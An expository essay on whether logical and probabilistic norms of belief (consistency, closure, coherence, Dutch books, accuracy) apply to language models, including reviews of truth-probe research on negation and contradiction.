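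So a few weights can predict a model's choices fairly well, with no list of beliefs and little help from the reasons the model gives. But the formula covers only one kind of choice, and Freedman and Toni fitted it separately for each model and subject. If a model believes that a drug is unsafe, that belief should also affect the letter it drafts to a patient and the warning it suggests for the label. To predict all of these from one finding, we need a state that combines with others in the same way across tasks. The argument therefore applies to predictions that carry over between tasks, and someone who only wants to predict choices between drugs can ignore it.

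### What an inspector could infer

Herrmann and Levinstein argue for consistency because it would let someone who measures a network's beliefs draw inferences from them. For example, if their method shows that a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, they want to be able to infer that it strongly disbelieves that Paris is not in France.

Closure would let us infer some of a model's beliefs from others. Suppose an engineer finds that a model in charge of a warehouse accepts that acetone is flammable and that nothing flammable may be stored next to the furnace. She would like to conclude that it also accepts that acetone may not be stored there. She can't probe for every consequence of the model's beliefs, because there are infinitely many. But if its beliefs aren't closed over at least this step, the two she found don't justify her conclusion.

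Convenience for an inspector may seem an odd reason to require consistency and closure of a network, and it is no evidence that the network has them. Herrmann and Levinstein openly accept this point. They want a state that plays the role of belief in the model and is also useful to the people interpreting it, and they think a state that nobody could read or rely on would not be worth calling a belief. This still leaves a danger of circularity, because a researcher who discards every probe with incoherent verdicts may end up with a coherent probe whatever the network is like. The remedy is to test the probe on sentences that were not used to choose it.

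Engineers can treat closure as a specification for a network to meet. The specification only has to cover the consequences that somebody will rely on. It would include the sentence about acetone and the furnace, but could leave out "acetone is flammable or Lima is in Japan".

### Harman's objections

The philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that logic gives us any rules for what to believe. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) points out that logic is about what follows from what, while reasoning is about changing one's beliefs, which can mean dropping some as well as adding others. A rule that told people to believe whatever follows from their beliefs would have many exceptions, unlike a law of logic, which has none.

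Suppose Ana believes that the bakery closes at six and that it is now seven. It follows that the bakery is closed, but she can see customers walking out with fresh bread. She should give up one of her two beliefs rather than conclude that the bakery is closed.

Even a harmless consequence of one's beliefs may not be worth believing. In *Change in View* (1986), Harman writes that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", a principle that *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes and disputes. Memory and time are limited, and someone who used them to derive consequences would have none left for anything else. Harman applies the principle only to explicit beliefs, because implicit ones take up no room. The objection therefore applies to a network that stores every consequence in its weights, but not to one that accepts a consequence when asked,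 though working out the answer still takes computation.

Harman finds exceptions to consistency too. People who discover a contradiction in their beliefs may not see how to remove it, or may not have time. He thinks they should then sometimes put up with it and try to isolate it, and that most people should treat philosophical paradoxes this way. Isolation would keep explosion from spreading the contradiction to their other beliefs.

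### Weaker norms

The reply to Harman is that he refutes only a crude rule. A "bridge principle" is any rule that leads from a fact about entailment to a norm about belief, and the crudest one is that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail. Besides the difficulties Harman raised, John Broome noticed that this rule has an absurd result. Every proposition entails itself, so the rule implies that people ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed the belief.

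In an unpublished 2004 paper, John MacFarlane classified the possible bridge principles by how they vary the crude rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his classification. The Oslo beliefs can illustrate each variation.

One revision changes what the "ought" applies to. Under the crude rule, if you believe the two facts about Norway, you ought to believe that Oslo is in Europe. Under the revised rule, you ought to avoid the combination of believing the two facts and not believing that Oslo is in Europe. You can comply by accepting the conclusion or by dropping a premise, so Ana does nothing wrong. The revised rule also avoids Broome's problem, because nobody can believe a proposition without believing it.

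Clutter is still a problem for the revised rule, since it requires an opinion on every consequence of the beliefs one keeps. A weaker rule avoids this by requiring only that if you believe the two facts, you do not *disbelieve* that Oslo is in Europe. Someone who has never thought about which continent Oslo is in satisfies this weaker rule. It is close to a consistency requirement, because it forbids accepting premises while rejecting what they entail.

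The "ought" can also be weaker. If believing the two facts gives you only a reason to believe that Oslo is in Europe, other reasons may outweigh it. A similar rule for contradictions would give people a reason to remove them, which fits Harman's advice about contradictions they cannot fix. An even weaker rule would only permit you to believe the conclusion.

Finally, a rule can be limited to entailments that the believer recognises. The encyclopedia describes a theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic but whose shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Nobody could reasonably be blamed for not believing it. However, under this restriction people who know less logic have fewer obligations, so the rule seems to reward ignorance.

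Which of these rules to apply to a network depends on the argument for applying it. The argument from truth supports a rule against rejecting what one's beliefs entail, and a model with no view on which continent Oslo is in would satisfy that rule. The engineer with the warehouse needs a stronger rule, because a model with no view about acetone and furnaces might put acetone next to a furnace.

### Whether such norms apply to a language model

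All these rules are meant for things that have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether the rules apply to language models. They call something irrational if it falls short of the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if those norms do not apply to it, as with a toaster.

They grant that a model's internal states represent the world, but argue that some models are still like the toaster because those representations are not beliefs. Belief has truth as its standard of correctness. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is defective even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen, whereas nothing is wrong with merely imagining it. The internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text do their job well if they improve its predictions,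 and a simplified, false picture of the world might do that better than an accurate one. On this view, falsehood alone does not make these states defective, as it would if they were beliefs.

Hofweber and colleagues also see no reason why such a model should be consistent. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, whereas a language model learns from text written by people who disagree with each other, so a model that reproduced their disagreements would be doing what it was trained to do.

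Further training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training adjusts the model's internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and truth can become part of their standard of correctness. Developers could get the same result by training a model on text they had selected for truth, or by connecting it to a camera. Inconsistent states would then conflict with the model's own standard, so the norm of consistency would apply. The argument gives no comparable reason for closure, since a model can have gaps in its beliefs without having any false ones.

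Hofweber and colleagues question their own solution because raters can only reward what they believe is true. They also note that a fine-tuned model is still under pressure to reproduce its original training text. A contradiction in its output may therefore be a failure of truthfulness or an accurate imitation of that text. Researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text whose consistency they control to find out which.

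Herrmann and Levinstein give a reason to doubt the first half of the argument. They think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do, because a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. For example, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, but it still produced creatures that track the truth about many things.

This alone does not refute Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that an accurate picture of the world may help a model predict text but deny that this makes truth the standard by which its states are correct or defective. The comparison with evolution is a bigger problem for them. If the only standard for a state is the goal of the process that produced it, then the standard for human beliefs is reproduction, and people have no beliefs in the required sense either. The natural reply is that the means to a goal can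 also set a standard. Hearts evolved because they helped animals survive by pumping blood, so a heart that doesn't pump is defective even if a machine keeps the patient alive. Likewise, if some state in a language model improves predictions by tracking the truth, then a false state of that kind is defective, and the model may have beliefs before anyone trains it to be truthful.

Herrmann and Levinstein stress that whether any state does this is an empirical question. The answer may differ by subject. Most published text about the multiplication table is true, so tracking the truth is a good way to predict it. Text about a popular myth is often false, so a model would also have to track what the writer is likely to think.

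Another difficulty with the approach of Hofweber and colleagues is that inspecting a finished network's weights may not show whether it is subject to the norm of consistency. They hold that a model trained on text selected for truth might have beliefs, whereas one trained on text that merely happened to be true would not. The two texts could be identical, and so could the weights of the two models.

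An engineer may not need to settle whether a network has beliefs before demanding that it be consistent. Passengers can complain if a railway timetable gives two departure times for the same train, even though a timetable has no beliefs.

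## Uncertain beliefs and the laws of probability

People hold most of their beliefs with varying degrees of confidence. Something similar seems true of language models, since a model computes a probability for every possible next token and a probe returns a score. Consistency and closure, as defined so far, apply to beliefs that a believer simply has or lacks. Small doubts about many beliefs can add up to serious doubt that all of them are true, and closure then requires people to believe that they are all true even when this is probably false.

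### The preface and the lottery

In the preface to a 1952 mathematics textbook, R. L. Wilder thanked his colleagues and took the blame for the errors that remained. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, pointed out that an author who sincerely writes such a preface has inconsistent beliefs. The author believes every claim in the book, but also believes that at least one of them is false, because readers found mistakes in earlier books. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable on its own.

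Suppose the book makes 100 claims, the author is 99% sure of each, and the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes errors in the others no more or less likely. The probability that all 100 are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so there is a 63% chance of at least one error. Even a book with 69 such claims is slightly more likely than not to contain one. If the author's beliefs were closed under adjunction, the step from separate beliefs to a single belief in all of them at once, the author would have to believe that the whole book is correct, although the odds are about seven to four against it. The problem is larger for a language model. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski's database holds 38.4 million statements extracted by prompting, and if each had a 99% chance of being true, we would expect about 384,000 of them to be false.

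The philosopher Henry Kyburg had published a similar puzzle in 1961. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, quotes Kyburg's later version, in which a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If high probability is ever enough for belief, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. By adjunction, one should then believe that no ticket will win, which contradicts one's belief that some ticket will.

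Both paradoxes arise if people should believe whatever they consider probable enough, a view the philosopher Richard Foley named the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that raising the probability threshold doesn't help. For a threshold of s, a lottery with 1/(1 − s) tickets is large enough to cause the problem, so a threshold of 0.99 takes 100 tickets and a threshold of 0.999999 takes a million.

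A probability threshold for belief preserves single-premise closure. If p entails q, then q is true in every possible world where p is true, so q is at least as probable as p and passes any threshold that p passes. If the threshold is above one half, nobody can believe both p and not-p, because their probabilities add up to 1. However, a threshold does not preserve adjunction or full consistency.

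### Giving up adjunction

Kyburg concluded that rational beliefs need not be closed under adjunction, and joked that philosophers who always insist on it suffer from "conjunctivitis". Foley and David Christensen have also defended this position. On this view, the author may believe each claim in the book, as well as the preface, without believing that all the claims are true.

Makinson was more hesitant in 1965. He suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not, and admitted the unwelcome result that the author would have to change some belief to make the set rational. In 2012 he was more willing to tolerate the inconsistency, provided that even the smallest group of beliefs that contradict one another is large and that removing the contradiction has serious drawbacks. The author's beliefs meet both conditions. Denying that the book contains errors would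 ignore experience, and deleting every claim that might be wrong would leave a very short book. The author could keep checking the claims, but at some point the time would be better spent on something else.

One could instead refuse to believe anything that is less than certain. Kyburg replied that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world. It would also make belief a poor guide to action. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Roorda, someone who believes that Millard Fillmore was the 13th US president can sensibly refuse a bet that pays a dollar if the belief is true and costs a million dollars if it is false. If believing it meant giving it probability 1, the bet would seem certain to win them a dollar.

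Igor Douven and others have tried to keep a threshold but make an exception for lotteries. In Douven's version, high probability does not justify believing a proposition if it belongs to a set of probable propositions, each of which stops being probable once one assumes the others. "Ticket 1 will lose" belongs to such a set, because if all the other tickets lose, ticket 1 must win. Korb found that this exception rules out almost everything. Suppose it will probably, but not certainly, rain in Bergen this month. For each ticket, form the statement "either it will not rain in Bergen this month or this ticket will lose". Each statement is probable, since each ticket will probably lose. But if all of them are true, it will not rain, because some ticket wins. The forecast of rain and these statements therefore form a set of the kind Douven excludes, and the same construction works for every other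 proposition that is probable but not certain.

### Beliefs that stay probable

Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure by requiring more than high probability. In his stability theory, a belief must also remain probable when the believer assumes any other proposition that they do not already disbelieve. In symbols, a person believes p exactly when

Pr(p | e) > s for every e that the person does not disbelieve

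where Pr(p | e) is the probability of p on the assumption that e is true, and the threshold s is at least one half.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that Alice owns a certain Ford, a 30% chance that Bob does, and a 10% chance that nobody in their office does. Someone believes that Alice or Bob owns it, and nothing more specific. The hardest test for this belief is to assume that Alice does not own the car. Bob's 30% is then three quarters of the remaining 40%, so "Alice or Bob" has a probability of 75%, and the belief passes if the threshold is one half.

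With that threshold, the theory amounts to requiring that each possibility a person leaves open be more probable than all the ruled-out possibilities combined. In the example, Bob has a probability of 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 for nobody. The person believes whatever is true in all the open possibilities, so their beliefs are closed, as in Hintikka's model. Their beliefs are also consistent as long as at least one possibility remains open.

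The theory avoids the lottery paradox because, under it, a person can't believe that ticket 1 will lose. A person could rule out ticket 1 only if every other ticket were more likely to win. Since all the tickets have the same chance, the person can believe only that some ticket will win.

This caution can be excessive. Kelly and Lin imagine a doctor who gives her patient Job a probability of 1/2 of surviving exactly one month, 1/4 of surviving exactly two, 1/8 of surviving exactly three, and so on. She is more than 99.9% sure that he will die within a year. However, the periods longer than twelve months are together exactly as probable as twelve months, so she may not rule them out while leaving twelve months open. The same is true of any other cutoff, so she may not believe that he will die within a year, or even within a century. Yet if she becomes very slightly more confident that he will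 survive exactly one month, and less confident that he will survive exactly three, then under the theory she may believe that he will be dead within two months.

The book's author has a similar problem. Suppose there are 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and the possibilities are all the combinations of true and false claims. Then the strongest belief the author may hold is that at least one claim is true. Each combination with errors is so improbable that the combinations with one more error are together more probable. But if the possibilities are the numbers of errors, the author may believe that there are at most two errors, which has a probability of 0.92.

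So what a person should believe depends on how they divide up the possibilities. Even in the lottery, someone who distinguishes only between "ticket 1 wins" and "another ticket wins" may believe that ticket 1 will lose. This dependence might be acceptable for people, who usually have some question in mind, but someone inspecting a network would have to choose the division for it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adapts Leitgeb's idea to language models, using probes to estimate the probabilities.

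Lin and Kelly proposed a different rule that also keeps closure. It excludes a possibility when some other possibility is more than t times as probable. If t is 1,000, the doctor can rule out every period longer than ten months, because surviving exactly one month is 1,024 times as probable as surviving exactly eleven. But the rule can lead people to believe things that are probably false. For the author, the combination with no errors is 99 times as probable as any combination with exactly one error. If t is 50, the author must believe the whole book, although the chance that it is entirely correct is 37%.

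The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that probabilities alone cannot determine what to believe. Suppose a bus hits your parked car at night, and you know that the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area, so the bus was blue with 90% probability. The probability is the same if the two local companies run equally many buses, but an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time says the bus was blue. Buchak thinks you may believe outright that a blue bus hit the car only in the second case, with the eyewitness, and points out that courts do not convict on statistics alone. If she is right, even a perfect reading of a network's probabilities would not be enough to determine what it ought to believe.

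### Probabilistic coherence

Richard Jeffrey suspected that philosophers could do without the yes-or-no notion of belief and talk only about degrees of belief. They would then need to replace consistency and closure with a requirement on degrees of belief, and the usual one is probabilistic coherence.

A probability distribution assigns each possible world a number no less than 0, and these numbers add up to 1. The probability of a proposition is the total for the worlds where it is true. A set of degrees of belief is coherent if some distribution produces all of them. Coherent degrees of belief therefore obey the familiar laws of probability. For instance, the degrees of belief in p and not-p must add up to 1, because exactly one of the two is true in each world.

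The author and the lottery player can both be coherent. The author gives each claim a probability of 0.99 and gives "this book contains an error" 0.63. The lottery player gives "this ticket will lose" 0.999999 for each ticket and gives "some ticket will win" 1. Neither has to give up any opinion or ignore how their opinions fit together.

Consistency is a special case of coherence, because complete certainty in several propositions is coherent exactly when they could all be true together. Coherence is less demanding than closure in one way, because it does not require people to have opinions about everything that follows from their beliefs. A person who is certain of the two facts about Norway can be coherent without ever having considered which continent Oslo is in. But if this person gives a probability to "Oslo is in Europe", it must be 1. Coherence is therefore close to the weaker norm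 that people should not reject what their beliefs entail.

But it does not remove the problem of logical omniscience. Chip, who is certain that his card's code is 107 but has never checked whether 107 is prime, would still have to give "my code is prime" a probability of 1.

### How uncertainty adds up

Coherence also limits how uncertain a conclusion can be when its premises are probable. Let the uncertainty u(p) of a proposition be 1 minus its probability. If premises p₁ to pₙ together entail q, then

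u(q) ≤ u(p₁) + u(p₂) + … + u(pₙ)

The philosopher Ernest Adams made this rule central to his logic of probability in the 1960s, and Makinson traces the idea back to George Boole in 1854. The rule follows because the premises entail the conclusion, so whenever the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore cannot exceed the probability that at least one premise is false, which in turn cannot exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false.

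If two premises each have a probability of 0.99, their conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.98. So if a coherent model is 99% sure that acetone is flammable and 99% sure that nothing flammable may go next to the furnace, the engineer with the warehouse can infer that it is at least 98% sure that acetone may not go there, provided that it has any view on the matter. With 100 premises at 0.99, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the rule guarantees nothing. The probability that the author's book is completely correct is above this minimum, because errors in independent claims sometimes occur together. In a lottery, two tickets never win together, so the probability that every ticket loses falls to the minimum of 0.

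Makinson compares adjunction to software that compresses digital images. Each use may lose a little, which does no harm if the original is sharp and the software is not used too often. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends Adams's rule to chains of inferences in which each step may also break the rule by a small amount. The conclusion's uncertainty is still at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties and the errors at each step. For example, if a chain starts from a premise with probability 0.99 and each of ten steps adds a new premise with probability 0.99, the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.89. If each step may also be off by 0.01, the minimum drops to 0.79.

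The rule also implies that if several propositions cannot all be true, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. If someone's probabilities are coherent and they believe only what they consider at least 99% probable, any inconsistent set of their beliefs must have at least 100 members. Three beliefs like those about Oslo could not all meet that threshold. So a coherent believer may well have a contradiction among many beliefs, as the author does, but a contradiction among a few confident beliefs shows that the believer is incoherent.

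### Bets and accuracy

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. If she treats these probabilities as fair prices, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back a dollar whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

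In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that connects such bets with the laws of probability. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it, a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

Half of this is easy to prove. If the forecaster's probabilities are coherent, they come from some probability distribution over the worlds. Under that distribution, every bet at her prices has an average profit of zero, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money in every world would have a positive average profit, so no such combination exists.

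The other half uses geometry. With two propositions, each pair of probabilities is a point on a sheet of paper, and so is each possible world, with 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. For rain and no rain, the two worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent points lie on the line between them. The forecaster's point, (0.6, 0.6), lies off that line. With more propositions, the coherent points form a solid shape with the worlds at its corners. A flat surface can always separate an incoherent point from this shape, and the surface's direction gives the bettor's stake on each proposition.

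Andrews stresses that the theorem works in both directions, so a model whose answers to a set of questions pass the test cannot fail any other test of probabilistic coherence on those answers. Checking only that the probabilities of each statement and its negation add up to 1 does not guarantee this.

It is less clear why bets should matter to belief. The forecaster could refuse to bet, and most people who ask a language model for a probability never offer it a bet. A guaranteed loss may still be a useful sign that something is wrong with her probabilities, but it does not explain what is wrong.

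James Joyce gave an argument in 1998 that does not mention bets, and Joel Predd and colleagues developed the mathematics in 2009. They showed that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible world. One common measure of distance from the truth is the Brier score, which squares the difference between each probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better. The totals here are for the forecaster's two probabilities together. If it rains, her total is

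(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52

If she had given 0.5 to both, it would have been 0.50. The figures are also 0.52 and 0.50 if the day stays dry. So she could have known without looking at the sky that 0.5 and 0.5 would be more accurate.

The improvement comes from moving to the nearest coherent point. Dragonevskiy shows that this reduces the total by at least the square of the distance moved, whatever the facts are. Moving to a different coherent point may not help. If the forecaster switched to 0 for rain and 1 for no rain, she would be coherent, but on a rainy day her total would rise from 0.52 to 2.

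The argument also depends on how we measure accuracy. If we add up the differences without squaring them, the forecaster's total is 1 whether she says 0.6 twice or 0.5 twice. The usual defence of squaring is that unsquared differences reward exaggeration. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely would expect a better score from saying 100%, whereas under the Brier score they would expect to do best by saying 60%.

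### The incoherence score

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn de Finetti's theorem into a measure, which they have used to compare 15 language models. The incoherence score is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee for each unit staked. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to n propositions, and the bettor stakes b₁ to bₙ on them, the score is

max over stakes of [ min over worlds of Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ) ]

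where wᵢ is 1 if the i-th proposition is true in that world and 0 if it is false. A negative stake is a bet against the proposition. The sizes of the stakes may add up to at most 1, since otherwise the bettor could make the profit as large as they liked by betting more.

The score also equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. Call this distance d. If the bets were priced at the coherent probabilities instead, the bettor's average profit would be zero. Returning to the model's prices changes each price by at most d, so with at most one unit staked, the average profit rises by at most d. The profit in the worst world is never above the average, so the score cannot exceed d. A standard theorem about zero-sum games shows that the bettor can guarantee a profit of d. Dragonevskiy gives a short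 proof of the equality and credits the result to earlier work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to A, 0.9 to "if A then B", and 0.5 to B. Here "if A then B" is the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. The first two propositions each have an uncertainty of 0.1, and together they entail B. By Adams's rule, B can have an uncertainty of at most 0.2, so coherence requires a probability of at least 0.8 for B, and the model's 0.5 is too low.

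A bettor can exploit this by staking a dollar against A, a dollar against "if A then B", and a dollar on B:

| World | Against A | Against "if A then B" | On B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | +$0.50 | $0.30 |
| A true, B false | −$0.10 | +$0.90 | −$0.50 | $0.30 |
| A false, B true | +$0.90 | −$0.10 | +$0.50 | $1.30 |
| A false, B false | +$0.90 | −$0.10 | −$0.50 | $0.30 |

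The bettor makes at least 30 cents on three dollars staked, or 0.1 per dollar. No other stakes can guarantee more per dollar, because a coherent set of probabilities, with 0.8 for A, 0.8 for "if A then B" and 0.6 for B, is at a distance of 0.1. So the score is exactly 0.1. The smallest repair changes all three probabilities by that amount, whereas B would have to rise by 0.3 if the other two stayed the same.

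Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the range just above, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, which is 0.7833, but it is a little over 0.033 higher. Betting equal amounts on the three forecasts guarantees a profit of a third of that gap, about 0.011 per unit staked.

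The score also measures contradictions between beliefs held with certainty. If a model is certain of n propositions that cannot all be true, but any n − 1 of them could be true together, a bettor can stake 1/n against each and is sure to win at least one of the bets. The score is then 1/n, which is also the smallest share of these beliefs that can be false.

Researchers can compute the score from the logical relations between propositions without knowing which propositions are true, so they can test forecasts of events that have not happened yet. The score depends on which questions they ask. Adding questions can raise it but never lower it, so a score of zero on ten questions may become positive on twenty. Andrews and Sarkar also caution that they measure a model's responses, which may not match anything it believes.

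Probabilities can score zero and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's answers to any question about stock prices are perfectly coherent, because they are all correct in one possible world. A model could likewise be certain that Oslo is in Sweden and that its people pay in Swedish kronor. No bettor could make a Dutch book against it, though someone who knew where Oslo is could still win money from it. The accuracy argument guarantees only that no other set of probabilities would be more accurate than the model's in every possible world, and many would be more accurate in the actual world.

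## Testing internal truth signals against logic

Andrews and Sarkar's score measures how coherent a model's stated probabilities are. Researchers can also test whether the values that probes read from a model's activations obey the laws of logic. They have mostly started with the simplest case, a statement and its negation.

Suppose a probe marks both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is not in Norway" as true. The network may really represent both as true, or the probe may have learned to detect something other than truth, such as whether a sentence names a city together with its own country. If the contradiction appears in the model's answers, the fault may also be in the step from representation to answer, which researchers call the read-out. In that case, the network represents both statements correctly but fails to use that information when it chooses its words. Each fault needs a different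 repair, so it matters which one an experiment has found.

### Searching for truth by consistency

Training a probe normally takes statements that people already know to be true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that does without these labels. Their contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations that gives opposite verdicts on opposite claims. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, restate the method, which works like this:

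1. Write each statement in two versions, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No."
2. Run both through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a probe that turns the activations for the "Yes" version into a number p⁺ between 0 and 1, and those for the "No" version into a number p⁻.

Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the statements:

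loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1, as coherence requires. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the values is close to 0. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a loss of 0.01, two values of 0.5 produce 0.25, and two values of 0.9 produce 1.45. If a probe's values for every pair add up to 1, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, so a researcher needs some other way to tell which end of the direction means "true".

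*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) describes a more serious problem. A probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a statement, such as whether it mentions an animal, instead of its truth. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every statement that has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every other statement, each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so the loss is zero.

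A simple probe can find only properties that the activations make available to it, and Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this limit is usually enough to make it find truth. They added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and the method often learned to tell the two words apart instead of telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The fault lies in the rule for choosing the probe. Many properties besides truth are consistent under negation, so this consistency cannot identify truth by itself. And because the method selects a probe for being consistent, the probe's consistency on its training pairs is no evidence about the network.

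### Negation and the geometry of truth

A probe trained on labelled statements can still fail to track truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann tested a kind of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on such statements. Its accuracy was over 80% on statements like those in its training data, but fell to between 40% and 60% on negated statements, which is close to guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored below 20%, because it would be right about a negated statement exactly when it was wrong about the original. They attributed the failure to the probing method, which had apparently found a property that accompanies truth only in affirmative sentences.

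Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler (2024) explained how this can happen in *Truth Is Universal*. They found that the activations represent truth along two directions. One direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The second also separates them, but the order of true and false reverses for negated statements. For simple statements about places, the second direction effectively indicates whether the place names belong together, regardless of "not".

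Some invented numbers show what this does to a probe. Suppose the first direction contributes 1 or −1 and the second contributes 1.5 or −1.5. In affirmative sentences the two always agree, so a probe trained only on those has no reason to separate them. If it weights each in proportion to its size, its score is the first number plus 1.5 times the second:

| Statement | Truth of the sentence | Do the names belong together? | Probe's score |
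|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway (true) | 1 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Oslo is in Sweden (false) | −1 | −1.5 | −3.25 |
| Oslo is not in Sweden (true) | 1 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Oslo is not in Norway (false) | −1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly, although the network represents the truth of all four. If the two contributions were equal, every negated sentence would score zero, and the probe couldn't separate the true ones from the false ones. If the first contribution were larger, the probe would classify both kinds correctly.

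Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested truth directions on affirmative and negated statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model with about 1.5 billion weights. Such probes are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements. How well a network appears to handle negation can therefore depend on which statements were used to fit the probe.

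A search for the strongest contrast between true and false statements may find a direction that reverses under negation instead of one that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini took pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, and looked for the direction along which the members of each pair differed most. In the model tested, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the direction that reverses under negation (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones), but only 0.157 with the direction that tracks truth in both kinds of statement.

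Mixing subjects also makes truth harder to detect. On 45 pairs of common facts, a single direction had an AUC of 0.938, and a probe that could combine directions had 0.989. On a mixture of two standard datasets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. A single direction represents truth poorly across varied material, at least in a model this small.

### Do more capable models represent truth more consistently?

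In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed probe failures to the networks rather than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on Meta's Llama models, using affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested each probe on negated statements about the same topic. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

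The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. The signal also depended on the model's trained weights. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, probes for truth had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. They concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

The bar for success was low, since any AUC above 0.5 counted. The conclusion about weak models is stronger than the test supports. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can fail in a network that represents the truth of negated ones, as the results from Qwen2.5-1.5B show. A fair reading is that in more capable models, the signal for the truth of the whole sentence is stronger relative to the signal for which names belong together. That would be a real change in the network, but it does not mean that the weaker models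 contradict themselves.

Bao and colleagues also tested statements joined by "and" or "or", using Llama-3.1-8B and probes trained on single statements. All the probes did better than chance, and on three topics they did notably better with "and" than with "or". However, a probe could pass both tests without distinguishing "and" from "or", which weakens the result as evidence of logic. If it averaged the truth of the two halves, it would rank "true and true" above every other conjunction and "false or false" below every other disjunction. A stricter test would check whether the probe ever gives a conjunction a higher value than one of its parts, which would violate the laws of probability.

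### A contradiction index

Sadiekh and colleagues returned to contrast-consistent search, but used it to measure contradictions instead of to find truths. They applied it to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion weights. Their statements came in pairs, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement has a "Yes" and a "No" version, so a pair yields four values. Writing p for the safe statement and q for the harmful one, the contradiction index is

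CI = p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

The index is high when the probe scores both statements high or both low. In one illustration, the probe gives 0.85 to the safe statement and 0.88 to the harmful one. If the "No" versions receive 0.15 and 0.12, the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or about 0.77. With 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, the index falls to about 0.20.

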